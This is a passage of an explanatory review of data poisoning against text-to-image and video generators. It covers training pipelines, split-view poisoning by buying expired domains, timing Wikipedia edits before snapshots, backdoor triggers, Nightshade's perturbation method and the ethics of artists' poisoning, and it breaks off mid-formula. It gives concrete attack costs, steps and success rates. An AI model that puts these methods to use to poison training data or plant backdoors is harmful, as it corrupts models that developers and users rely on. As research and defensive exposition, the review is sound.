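# Data poisoning of image and video generators trained on web data

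## How image and video generators learn from the web, and what poisoning is

A text-to-image generator turns a written description into a picture, and a text-to-video generator turns one into a short clip. Both learn from very large collections of captioned images or clips, much of which come from public web pages. Data poisoning means planting material in such a collection to change what the trained model produces. For example, someone who wanted a future model to draw cats when users ask for dogs could publish pictures designed to cause this and wait for a developer to collect them. Whether this works depends heavily on what happens to the pictures before a model is trained on them.

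### From a web page to a training set

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a dog on a lawn. The page's code contains the image's address and often some alt text, a short description that appears if the image fails to load and that screen readers speak aloud. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, copies the page's code into one of its snapshots, which come out about once a month and cover around 3 billion pages each.

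Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, turned those snapshots into the open dataset used to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. They searched the page code for images with alt text, downloaded the images, and threw out pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. They then used a model called CLIP to score how well each image matched its text, and discarded English pairs that scored under 0.28. This filter removed around 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs. The dog photograph, with the alt text "brown dog on a lawn", would probably have passed. According to Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, developers typically moderated such data only by removing pairs whose captions were inadequate or did not fit the image.

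Newer pipelines filter more strictly and usually replace the captions. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes an image generator trained on about 800 million images from public and private sources. Nine automatic steps screened out broken files, small images, pornography, watermarks, blur, bad exposure, near-duplicates and similar problems. GPT-4.1 then wrote a new caption for every image, averaging 109 words, because alt text is often short, vague or wrong. The words that the dog's owner typed never reach a model of this kind, and none of the nine steps compares the image with those words. Some pipelines still make that comparison. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, reports that the pipeline for Alibaba's Qwen-Image scores how well image and text match before a vision-language model relabels the images.

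Training runs in stages, and the first, pretraining, uses the most data. *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan Foundation Model Team, 2025) describes a video generator that started on 5 billion still images, moved on to 800 million video clips, and later continued on 1 million clips for each task. Fine-tuning followed, a short round on material selected still more strictly for looks, clarity and smooth motion. One poisoned sample is therefore one in 5 billion at the start and one in a million near the end. But Tencent took the late material from what it calls premium datasets, so it is harder to get a poisoned sample into the stage where it would make up the largest share of the data.

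Here, continued training means updating a finished model on newly collected data, whereas Tencent's "continuing training" was a step in one planned schedule. Shan and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were all made by updating earlier versions. Training the first version from scratch cost about $600,000, which makes updating an existing model attractive. Because developers update models this way, a poisoned photograph posted today can still affect the next release of an existing model.

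Developers of commercial systems describe the same stages in less detail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists publicly available internet data among its training sources, and Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes images and videos that Google filtered, deduplicated and captioned with its Gemini models. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reviews the documentation of 13 image generators. For three of them, the documentation contained nothing concrete about the training data. Nine of the other ten used images from the internet.

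### How a latent diffusion model learns from one pair

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to reduce the computation needed for training. A network called the image encoder, $\mathcal{E}$, first compresses the photograph $x$ into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$. The generator does all its learning on these latents. A matching decoder turns a latent back into an image that looks almost the same as the original.

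Next, the training program adds random noise to the latent:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a grid of random numbers the same size as $z$, and $t$ is a step number that sets the amount of noise. The factor $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so the dog is still mostly there at small $t$ and almost entirely replaced by noise at large $t$.

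Meanwhile a text encoder $\tau_\theta$ turns the caption $y$ into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. These enter the denoising network by cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

The network computes the queries $Q$ from the noisy latent, with one row for each location in the image, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the caption. The product $QK^{T}$ contains a score for each pair of location and word. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax turns each location's scores into weights that add up to 1. Each location then receives a mixture of the word values with those weights, which is how the word "dog" influences a particular patch of the picture.

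The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ has to estimate the noise that the program added, and the loss measures how far off it was:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The expression inside the bars is the true noise minus the network's estimate, given the noisy latent, the step number and the caption. The bars with the small 2s mean the sum of the squared differences. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training pairs, noise and steps, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which training repeatedly adjusts to make $L$ smaller. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder along with the denoiser, whereas Stable Diffusion uses a pretrained text encoder and trains only the denoiser. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and a prompt, removes a little of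 the estimated noise at each step, and decodes the result.

This loss has no term for whether the caption is true. If a photograph of a cat is paired with the words "brown dog on a lawn", training pushes the weights towards recovering a cat when the caption contains "dog". One such pair has very little effect, and every correctly captioned picture of a dog pushes the weights the other way. But a poisoner only has to outweigh the clean pairs for one word and closely related words, which are far fewer than the pairs in the whole dataset. The loss also depends on the latent $z$ and not directly on the pixels, so an image that looks like a dog to people but has a latent close to a cat's will train the model much as a picture of a cat would.

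Many current generators use flow matching instead of noise prediction. In its common form, rectified flow, training mixes image and noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\epsilon$ with $t$ now running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity $\epsilon - z$, the direction of travel along that line. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, combined this with a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, whose shared attention layers process both image and text vectors. The caption still steers the prediction, and a false caption still supplies a wrong target. Only an experiment can show whether an attack needs the same number of samples against both kinds of model.

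Video generators also have to model change over time. The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* describes an encoder that compresses a clip 16-fold along each spatial dimension and 4-fold along the time axis. The layers of a video denoiser share information between frames so that motion stays coherent. Uploaded videos also have to be cut into short clips before training. For *LAION-BVD*, an open collection of 80 million web videos, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) split a sample of the videos at scene changes and had a captioner describe each clip in 20 words or less from up to 32 of its frames. (They tested the captioned clips on models that match video to text, not on a generator.) Someone who plants a video therefore has little control over where the cuts fall or which frames the captioner receives. A poisoned photograph could in principle affect a video generator too, because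 Tencent kept mixing still images into HunyuanVideo 1.5's training after the video stages began.

### CLIP and its three uses

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors in the same space. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs and raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairings while lowering it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way. After training, a photograph of a dog scores higher with "a dog on a lawn" than with "a cat on a lawn".

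In filtering, CLIP's similarity score decides which image-text pairs stay in the dataset, as with LAION-5B's threshold of 0.28. In evaluation, researchers use CLIP to classify a poisoned model's pictures, for example to check whether its output for "dog" still counts as a dog. CLIP's text half can also serve as the generator's text encoder. *Generative Models* (2026) reports that the first Stable Diffusion versions used only this encoder, which captures concepts and styles well but spatial arrangement poorly. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux combine CLIP with T5, a text-only language model (*DiTailed*, 2026), while *Lens* uses the language model GPT-OSS instead of a CLIP text encoder.

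CLIP is used for both filtering and evaluation, so researchers who build images to mislead CLIP and then measure success with it can mistake a scoring error for an effect of the attack. Shan and colleagues also had people inspect the outputs, which makes their success figures easier to trust.

### What counts as poisoning

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In a prompt attack, by contrast, a user words a request to get around a restriction, which affects that user's output but leaves the model's weights unchanged. NIST uses the term model poisoning for attacks that edit the weights directly, for example when an attacker uploads a sabotaged model for others to download. Stealing a model's weights breaches secrecy but need not alter the model.

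Bad data can also arrive by accident. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that LAION-5B contained an estimated 700 million duplicate images, and that its makers released a cleaned version after links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found in it. These faults are serious, but they are not poisoning, which requires someone who intends to change the model.

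In an attack that makes a generator produce cats when prompted for dogs, "dog" is the attacked concept and "cat" is the substitute concept. A dirty-label poison for this attack is an unaltered photograph of a cat with a caption about a dog. Anyone who looks at the pair can see the mismatch, an alignment filter may catch it, and a captioner will replace the false caption with one that says "cat".

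A clean-label poison is a poisoned image whose caption matches what people see in it. For example, an attacker might take a photograph of a dog, captioned as a dog, and add a perturbation, a pixel change too small for people to notice easily, that moves the image's latent towards that of a cat. Replacing the caption does not remove the poison, because the captioner would also write "dog". The attack's weakness is that the perturbation must be computed against a particular encoder, and Wu and colleagues expect such samples to have little effect on models that represent images differently. NIST uses "clean-label" slightly differently, for attacks in which the adversary does not control the label.

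Dirty-label and clean-label samples can both make a model draw cats for every prompt about dogs. A backdoored model draws dogs as usual and switches to cats only when the prompt contains a trigger. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a dog in an overturned umbrella, and a short marker in front of the sentence makes the model draw a cat in the umbrella. *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, gives a trigger that is much harder to spot, the word "phôto" with an accent on the first o. "Backdoor" describes what the model has learned, while "dirty-label" and "clean-label" describe samples, so a backdoor may come from either kind of sample or from tampering with the training itself.

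### Three levels of attacker access

A poisoning attack is realistic only if an attacker could plausibly get the access it assumes. The weakest attacker can only publish web content, and cannot control whether a developer collects an image, which filters the developer applies, or what caption the image ends up with. Wu and colleagues study roughly this kind of attacker, who gets a small number of images into the dataset while the developer's captioner writes the captions.

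A stronger attacker supplies both the image and the caption used in training. Shan and colleagues assume an attacker like this, with no access to the rest of the pipeline. When developers trained on alt text, anyone with a web page could supply both, as long as the pair passed the filter. When a captioning model writes the captions instead, the publisher directly controls only the image. A dirty-label result from 2023 therefore shows what a web publisher could do to a model trained on alt text, but it may overstate what the same publisher could do to one trained on machine-written captions.

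The strongest attacker controls the training run. Zhai and colleagues need this control for their dog-to-cat backdoor because they change the loss. They take photographs of cats, replace "cat" with "dog" in the captions and add the trigger. They then train the model to give, for these altered captions, the noise estimate that a frozen clean copy gives for the original captions. A second loss term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary dog captions close to that of the clean copy. The method uses at most 500 images of the two animals, but an attacker who only posts images online cannot change the loss. The attack is possible if the victim outsources training or downloads a model that someone has already tampered with. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BadVideo*, likewise assume that a customer hands the fine-tuning of a video model to a dishonest contractor. Their poison consists of captioned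 clips and they use standard fine-tuning, so an attacker with less access might do something similar, but the contractor also controls the amount of poison and how the training runs.

What an attacker knows is separate from what an attacker can change. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its weights, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it. Shan and colleagues' attacker cannot change the victim's training process but can compute perturbations on an openly released generator. Wu and colleagues first assume full knowledge of the captioner and later drop that assumption.

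## How planted content gets into a training set

Most research on poisoning starts with the poisoned samples already in the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could get them there. Someone who posts a picture can't be sure that a crawler will find it, though as far as anyone can tell, artists and activists rely on this method. The paper describes two much more reliable attacks, which use information that the makers of a dataset publish. One uses the list of web addresses in the dataset, and the other uses the schedule on which someone copies a website.

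### Buying the domain behind a picture

LAION-5B is a list of web addresses and captions, so anyone training on it must download the pictures from the websites that host them. Many large image datasets work this way because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage their makers from distributing copies. The makers look at each picture when they compile the list, but a user may download it years later. Unless somebody checks that the file is still the same, an attacker can poison the training set by changing the picture in between, which is called split-view poisoning.

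The easiest way to take over an image's web address is to buy its domain name. Owners rent these names, and when one stops paying, anyone else can register the name and choose what the server sends when someone requests the old image. The new owner doesn't need to know when those requests will come.

The buyer of an expired domain cannot change the captions in the published list, but can choose which ones to target. Someone who wants a model to draw cats for "dog" could look for expired domains that used to host pictures with "dog" in the caption, and put pictures of cats there. This produces dirty-label poison using the existing captions. It also gets around the original screening, because LAION-5B's CLIP match scores were computed on the old pictures. To catch the mismatch, a developer would have to run an alignment filter again after downloading. If the developer replaces the captions,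 the attacker would need clean-label poison.

To find out what buying expired domains would cost, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets. They ran the lookups from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale. They left out domains held by resellers, which tend to be expensive and slow to buy, and sorted the rest by pictures per dollar.

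At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 pictures in the first or 75,000 in the second. According to the paper, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of a dataset, depending on which of the ten was targeted. The table in the current version of the paper has somewhat lower minimums, from about 0.01% to 0.61%, and includes three newer datasets. The table below takes its percentages from that version, and its last column multiplies them by the size of each dataset.

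| Dataset | Released | Size | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Pictures that buys, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (celebrity faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

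Older datasets usually have a larger share of expired domains, but COYO-700M was exposed on the day it was released, 30 August 2022. $1,000 would have bought enough expired domains that day to control 0.1% of the dataset. Collecting it had taken nearly a year, and some of the first websites visited had lapsed by the time it was finished.

Buying a domain only affects people who download the dataset afterwards, so the researchers also had to find out whether anyone still did. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, three that had hosted the most pictures and three chosen at random, and logged every request for a year from August 2022. About 15 million requests arrived each month. To separate dataset downloads from ordinary crawlers and stray visitors, they counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains, including at least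 one from each of the six, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for pictures in that dataset. For CC-3M, this cut the count from 2,401 IP addresses a month to 64.

By this measure they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The count is probably low, because it misses anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses. The logs also showed users requesting images in the order of the Conceptual 12M dataset's list. That order is random, so they were very likely downloading the dataset. People usually downloaded subsets such as LAION-Aesthetics rather than entire billion-image datasets, so an attacker would do better to buy pictures that the popular subsets include. The researchers' servers answered every request with a "not found" error, so no downloads were poisoned.

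### What swapped pictures did to a CLIP model

Carlini and colleagues then tested whether swapped pictures could change a model, using CLIP rather than an image generator. They chose ten object names, such as "apple", that each appeared in at least 1,000 captions for images on cheap expired domains. For each name, they took one unrelated picture and, in their own copy of LAION-400M, paired it with 1,000 of those captions. After training on enough of these pairs, CLIP should classify the picture paired with "apple" captions as an apple.

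They did the same with ten harmless pictures and captions that the LAION-400M index marked as unsafe. This attack targeted the kind of safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which compares a picture's CLIP vector with the vectors for a list of forbidden concepts. If the attack worked, the filter would reject a harmless picture.

All 20 attacks were tested in a single training run because retraining CLIP is expensive. The misclassification attack worked for 60% of its targets. The paper reports the unsafe-content attack's success rate as 90% in one place and above 90% in another. Each goal had only ten target pictures, so one success more or fewer would change either rate by ten percentage points. Each attack changed 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and all 20 together changed about 0.005%. The domains for each set of ten attacks would have cost less than $1,000.

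So an attacker who can't edit captions can still plant a false association. But the experiment is a poor guide to how many pictures it would take to change what a generator draws. CLIP only had to learn about one picture, which it saw 1,000 times in every pass through the data. The poison would have to outweigh the clean apple pictures to change a generator. A pipeline that removes near-duplicates, as Lens's does, would probably also remove nearly all of the 1,000 copies. A poisoned CLIP might still harm a generator that uses it as a text encoder or to filter data, but the paper doesn't train a generator to test this.

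### Timing an edit before a snapshot

Frontrunning poisoning suits an attacker who can change a page only briefly. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random moment will rarely end up in a dataset. However, Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site and instead publishes complete copies, which dataset makers use. If a bad edit is online when the copy is made, it stays in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it a minute later.

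English Wikipedia starts a copy of its articles on the 1st and the 20th of each month. The process takes nearly a day and copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Using earlier copies, Carlini and colleagues could predict when an article would be copied, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. They made no edits themselves. To estimate how long a bad edit lasts, they examined 18 months of edit history and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

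They combined the two into an estimate of how many malicious edits would get through. Suppose the attacker edits article $i$ at the predicted copying time $\hat{t}_i$ plus some fixed adjustment $a$. The share of successful edits is then at least

$$\mathcal{A}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\bigl(1 - p_{\text{rev}}(\hat{t}_i + a;\, t_i^{\text{high}})\bigr)\cdot\bigl(1 - \mathbb{1}[\hat{t}_i + a > t_i^{\text{low}}]\bigr)$$

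Here $D$ is the set of articles, and $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$ are the earliest and latest times at which article $i$ could have been copied. The first factor is the probability that nobody reverts the edit before $t_i^{\text{high}}$. The second is 0 if the edit comes after $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and 1 otherwise. An edit therefore counts only if it would be in place at every possible copying time. With the best choice of $a$, the result is 0.065, or 6.5% of articles.

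That figure assumes that Wikipedia does nothing to stop someone who edits thousands of pages in a day. In practice it would limit or ban the account, as the researchers acknowledge. They also picked the best $a$ with hindsight. But they allow the attacker only one try per article, and a determined vandal could come back. They repeated the estimate for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than English, mostly because copying a smaller Wikipedia takes less time and is easier to predict. The median was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%.

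This matters mainly for language models, which rely heavily on these snapshots. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model. Some image datasets include pictures from Wikipedia articles, but they list them by web address, so an attacker would have to keep a false picture online until somebody downloaded it. Wikipedia's volunteers would probably remove it first.

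### Publishing and waiting for a crawler

The remaining route is to publish pictures online and wait for a scraper to collect them. The publisher doesn't need a list of the dataset's image URLs or the schedule for collecting them, but cannot know how many copies of a picture, if any, reach a training set.

The best evidence that deliberately bad content gets through this way is about text and code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tracked the output of three tools that opponents of AI have put online. Two were tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. The third, Poison Fountain, sends crawlers text and code that read normally but contain deliberate errors. The researchers found 564 distinct documents from these tools in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a released dataset for training language models.

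Zhang and colleagues also put samples of the output through public filtering pipelines. Two thirds of the code from Poison Fountain (66.5%) had made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. For text from a tarpit, a trivial formatting change raised the share that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%. The filters evidently check a document's form rather than its accuracy. Many image filters also judge form, such as size and sharpness. But Zhang and colleagues traced no images, and one page in FineWeb is a very small amount, so their results can't be used to estimate how much poison an image dataset is likely to contain.

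Website owners can also send crawlers different pictures from the ones visitors see. Kudurru, a tool made by the startup Spawning, detects attempts to scrape images from a site in bulk. The owner can then block the scraper or send it pictures that don't match its request. TRT World's *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats*, an AFP story from before Nightshade came out, reported that more than a thousand websites had joined. If the scraper pairs the substituted pictures with the original alt text, they become dirty-label poison without anyone having to buy a domain.

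A website that blocks AI crawlers also keeps them from collecting any poisoned content it hosts. Far more website owners seem to prefer blocking to poisoning. Zhang and colleagues report that more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for other sites, had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025.

### Old lists and private crawls

Carlini and colleagues took their measurements in 2022 and 2023, and more links have broken since. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had to keep sampling addresses at random from a cleaned LAION release to get 10,000 working pictures, because a large portion had gone offline. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines a random 1,000 addresses in the DataComp CommonPool dataset that no longer deliver a picture. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages,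 had a record of 21.3% of them, mostly from before 2022. The missing pictures had slightly higher CLIP match scores than those that still loaded, so the dead links aren't limited to low-quality pictures that a filter would remove anyway.

Only some dead links give an attacker a domain to buy, because pictures also vanish when people delete them from websites that still exist. Carlini and colleagues found that about 12% of the pictures in CC-3M were gone by 2023, but only 1.04% of the dataset had been on expired domains the year before. The newer reports of link decay therefore make it likely that more domains have lapsed, but they can't be used to calculate the current price of buying those domains.

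People still build on the old lists. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) released new captions for about 490 million images, including about 325.5 million from DataComp and more than 100 million from LAION subsets. Such recaptioning would probably correct most dirty-label poison.

Checks on the pictures tend to be weaker. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that downloads 100,000 pictures for Incidents1M, another dataset shared as a list of addresses. The program throws out incomplete files and error pages downloaded in place of images. A split-view attacker would supply a complete picture of something else, which would get through that step.

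Some dataset makers have addressed the risk that files change after a dataset is published. The pictures in *Public Domain 12M* (2024) are free of copyright, so its makers can store and distribute copies. Six of the datasets whose maintainers were warned by Carlini and colleagues now come with hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal a changed file, but downloaders don't have to check them.

A laboratory that runs its own crawler can save each picture when it collects the caption, so nobody can swap the file in between. Outsiders also have no list of domains to choose from and don't know when the crawler will come. Buying a domain today doesn't affect a company that downloaded LAION in 2022 and kept the files, either. A private crawler might still visit an expired domain, since other pages may link to it, but the domain's new owner would have to publish images and wait for the crawler like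 any other site owner.

It is unclear how many commercial models still depend on public lists. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes LAION-Aesthetics as widely used for training and fine-tuning image generators, but adds that developers now disclose so little that it is hard to tell how far current models rely on LAION. An attacker who publishes poisoned images and waits for them to be collected can succeed against any developer who trains on pictures from the web, with or without a public list.

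### The search for past attacks

The domain attack had been possible for years before Carlini and colleagues described it, so they checked whether anyone had already used it. They looked for domains that had changed owners since a dataset was released and now served different images.

For CC-3M, the original images were available for comparison. Only one domain with more than ten images fitted the pattern. A reseller had bought it and answered every image request with an advertisement. This puts false image-caption pairs into the dataset, but it isn't poisoning in the sense used here, because the reseller wanted to show adverts, not influence a model. A stricter comparison, which flags any change to a file, found two more domains. Both registrations had lapsed for a while, but the owners were still the same, and the files had changed only because the sites had saved their images in a new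 format.

LAION-400M was harder to check because no one had kept the original pictures. The researchers compared the original CLIP vectors with those of their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August about 183 million pictures had changed at least slightly, and more than 4 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. They inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious.

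This makes a large domain-buying attack on either dataset before late 2022 unlikely. A small one could have gone unnoticed among 183 million harmless changes, especially if the attacker used perturbations that barely change a picture's CLIP vector. The search also couldn't have found poisoned pictures that people published on their own websites before the dataset was built, because those pictures never changed. The search ended more than a year before artists had a poisoning tool.

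### Artists and the movement to poison AI

The two best-known tools, both made by Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago, add a perturbation to a picture before the artist posts it. Glaze, released in March 2023, is meant to stop a model from learning an artist's style. Nightshade, released in January 2024, is meant to corrupt what a model learns about the thing in the picture, so that the model confuses dogs with cats, for example.

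Artists took to both tools quickly. Nightshade had an early count of 250,000 downloads in five days (University of Chicago, *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days*, 2024). Glaze had passed 1.6 million downloads before Nightshade came out, according to TRT World. In University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, Zhao says Glaze reached five million downloads in its first 21 months, or by about the end of 2024, and almost seven million by the time of the article.

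These download counts don't show how many pictures have been poisoned, because one person may download several versions and another may install the program and never use it. Glaze also accounts for most of the downloads, and it protects one artist's style, whereas Nightshade is supposed to make a model worse at drawing ordinary things for everyone. Glaze has also been updated more recently. University of Chicago's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* announces Glaze 2.2 with support for Nvidia's 50-series graphics cards, while the newest version on University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) is a bug fix from April 2024. In April 2026 Zhao started a non-profit organisation, ETCH, to make more tools for creative workers. Lovelace (2026), in *Creators' hero unveils ethical tech venture in fight to preserve human creativity*, reported that ETCH's first product detects AI-generated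 music.

Opposition to AI has grown well beyond artists. The largest anti-AI Reddit forum that Zhang and colleagues studied received 47,035 posts in its first 15 months, up to June 2026. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to flood the internet with misleading or corrupted material to make future models too unreliable to use.

People in the movement discuss poisoning less than its name suggests. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 actions against AI that people discussed or said they had taken. In the communities devoted to the conflict over AI, 55.8% of the actions were aimed at crawling or training data, mostly through image cloaking (altering one's own pictures so that models misread them). Only 4.6% involved data poisoning. Nightshade fits both descriptions, so the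 4.6% figure may omit some uses of it. Forum posts also show only what people choose to discuss, and someone seriously planning to poison a model might keep quiet.

### Whether poisoning is legal or justified

Supporters see poisoning as protest. SoylentNews' *In the face of rampant AI*, a reprint of an April 2026 essay from The Conversation, compares it to hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls during a labour dispute. The essay argues that civil disobedience can be justified when legal practices cause serious injustice, and that the mass use of creative work without consent may be such a case. T. J. Thomson, who researches visual communication, has also defended poisoning as a response to an intrusion on artists' moral rights. The comparison with civil disobedience is weakened by the essay's main example, Rosa Parks, because she protested openly, while a poisoned picture works only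 as long as the developer doesn't recognise it.

The legal position of individuals who poison data is unsettled. According to the same essay, the EU's AI Act requires measures to prevent and detect data poisoning, and such duties usually fall on developers. Individuals might face criminal penalties under American or British computer-misuse law, and would probably breach the AI companies' terms of service. A lot may depend on their method. An artist who alters pictures on a personal website does not affect a company that doesn't collect them, while someone who vandalises Wikipedia so that a snapshot captures the edits also misleads its readers.

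Critics worry most about who poisoning will hurt. TechRadar argues that commercial chatbots are hard to poison because AI companies filter and review their data, but that systems for hospitals or banks may be easier targets because they often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. In the Polish essay *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that people can often manipulate models but doubts that this amounts to resistance against the exploitation of creative work. Nightshade's risk to hospitals looks small. Zhao, its maker, told an audience member at a talk that it could not interfere with traditional AI tools such as classifiers, though this is only his own assurance and doesn't cover people who spread false medical text. A more likely side effect is that poisoned pictures do more damage to small open projects, which work from public lists with simple filters, than to the companies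 artists are angry with.

No published study has shown that poisoned web content changed the output of a deployed image or video generator, whether commercial or open. The successful attacks come from researchers who poisoned their own training runs. Poisoning of a deployed model would also be hard to prove. A user might notice that a commercial model draws a word badly, but only the company could search the training data for the cause, and it would have little reason to publish what it found.

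## Making a model draw the wrong thing for an ordinary word

Clean pictures in a training set dilute the effect of poisoned ones, and an attacker may have only a few hundred pictures of cats to add to a dataset of several hundred million images. Traditional poisoning attacks typically needed poisoned samples to make up close to 20% of the training set, according to Shan and colleagues. Their own attacks on image generators needed far fewer poisoned samples, because each attack only had to change what the model learned about a single word.

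### Few pictures for each word

Shan and colleagues counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a popular subset of LAION-5B with about 600 million image-caption pairs. Over 92% of the nouns each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the pairs, or fewer than 240,000 pictures. They call this "concept sparsity". Even when they included pictures captioned with closely related words, over 92% of the nouns still each accounted for less than 0.2% of the dataset.

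An artist can't realistically make enough pictures to outnumber 240,000, but continued training uses only the new data, which is a much smaller set. If a developer updates a model with 100,000 pairs drawn at random from LAION-Aesthetic, a noun that appears in 0.04% of pairs will turn up in about 40 of them. The pictures from the original training affect the update only through the model's existing weights.

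### What plain mislabelling achieves

As a baseline, Shan and colleagues tried dirty-label poison on 121 concepts: 91 everyday objects, such as dogs and boats, and 30 art styles. They trained a small latent diffusion model from scratch on a million pairs. They also took three models that were already trained (Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd) and updated them with 100,000 clean pairs plus the poison.

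The researchers measured success in two ways. First, they used CLIP to sort each generated picture into one of the 121 concepts, and counted an attack as successful if CLIP classified the picture as the substitute. With unpoisoned models, this classification occurred less than 8% of the time. Second, they recruited 185 people online to rate, on a five-point scale, how accurately the substitute's name described a picture. They counted the top two ratings as success.

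The model trained from scratch had an average of 2,260 clean training pairs related to each concept. With 500 poisoned samples, the attack success rate was 77% as measured by CLIP and 82% as judged by people. With 1,000, the rates were 92% and 98%, respectively. The other three models had been trained on about 986,000 related pairs per concept before the attack, but it still worked about 85% of the time with 750 poisoned samples and more than 90% of the time with 1,000. The CLIP and human results were fairly close, so these figures are unlikely to come from errors in CLIP's scoring.

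The pretrained models had been trained on over 400 times as many relevant clean pictures as the small model, yet 1,000 poisoned samples worked about equally well on both. This suggests that clean pictures in the current round of training matter much more than those from earlier training. A random draw of 100,000 pairs would contain only about 160 related to each concept, so 750 poisoned samples would outnumber the clean ones by more than four to one.

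Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style covers the whole picture while an object takes up only part of it. Rarer concepts were also easier to corrupt, and this pattern was stronger when the researchers measured rarity by counting related words as well as the word itself.

### How Nightshade gets more from each sample

Dirty-label samples are easy to spot, and one person would struggle to get 1,000 of them into a dataset. Nightshade, the method behind the tool that artists downloaded, addresses both problems.

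To make a model draw cats for the word "dog", Nightshade first selects real captions whose text-encoder vectors lie close to that of "dog". Many real captions that mention a dog are mostly about something else, such as a beach or a birthday party, so part of what the model learns from them has nothing to do with dogs. Nightshade then prompts a clean generator with "a photo of a cat", which produces typical cats that look more alike than those in collected photographs. These generated images, called anchors, serve only as targets for the perturbation and never enter the training set.

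For each caption, Nightshade takes the real dog photograph $x_t$ that goes with it and one anchor picture of a cat, $x_a$, and looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\bigl(F(x_t+\delta),\,F(x_a)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta| < p$$

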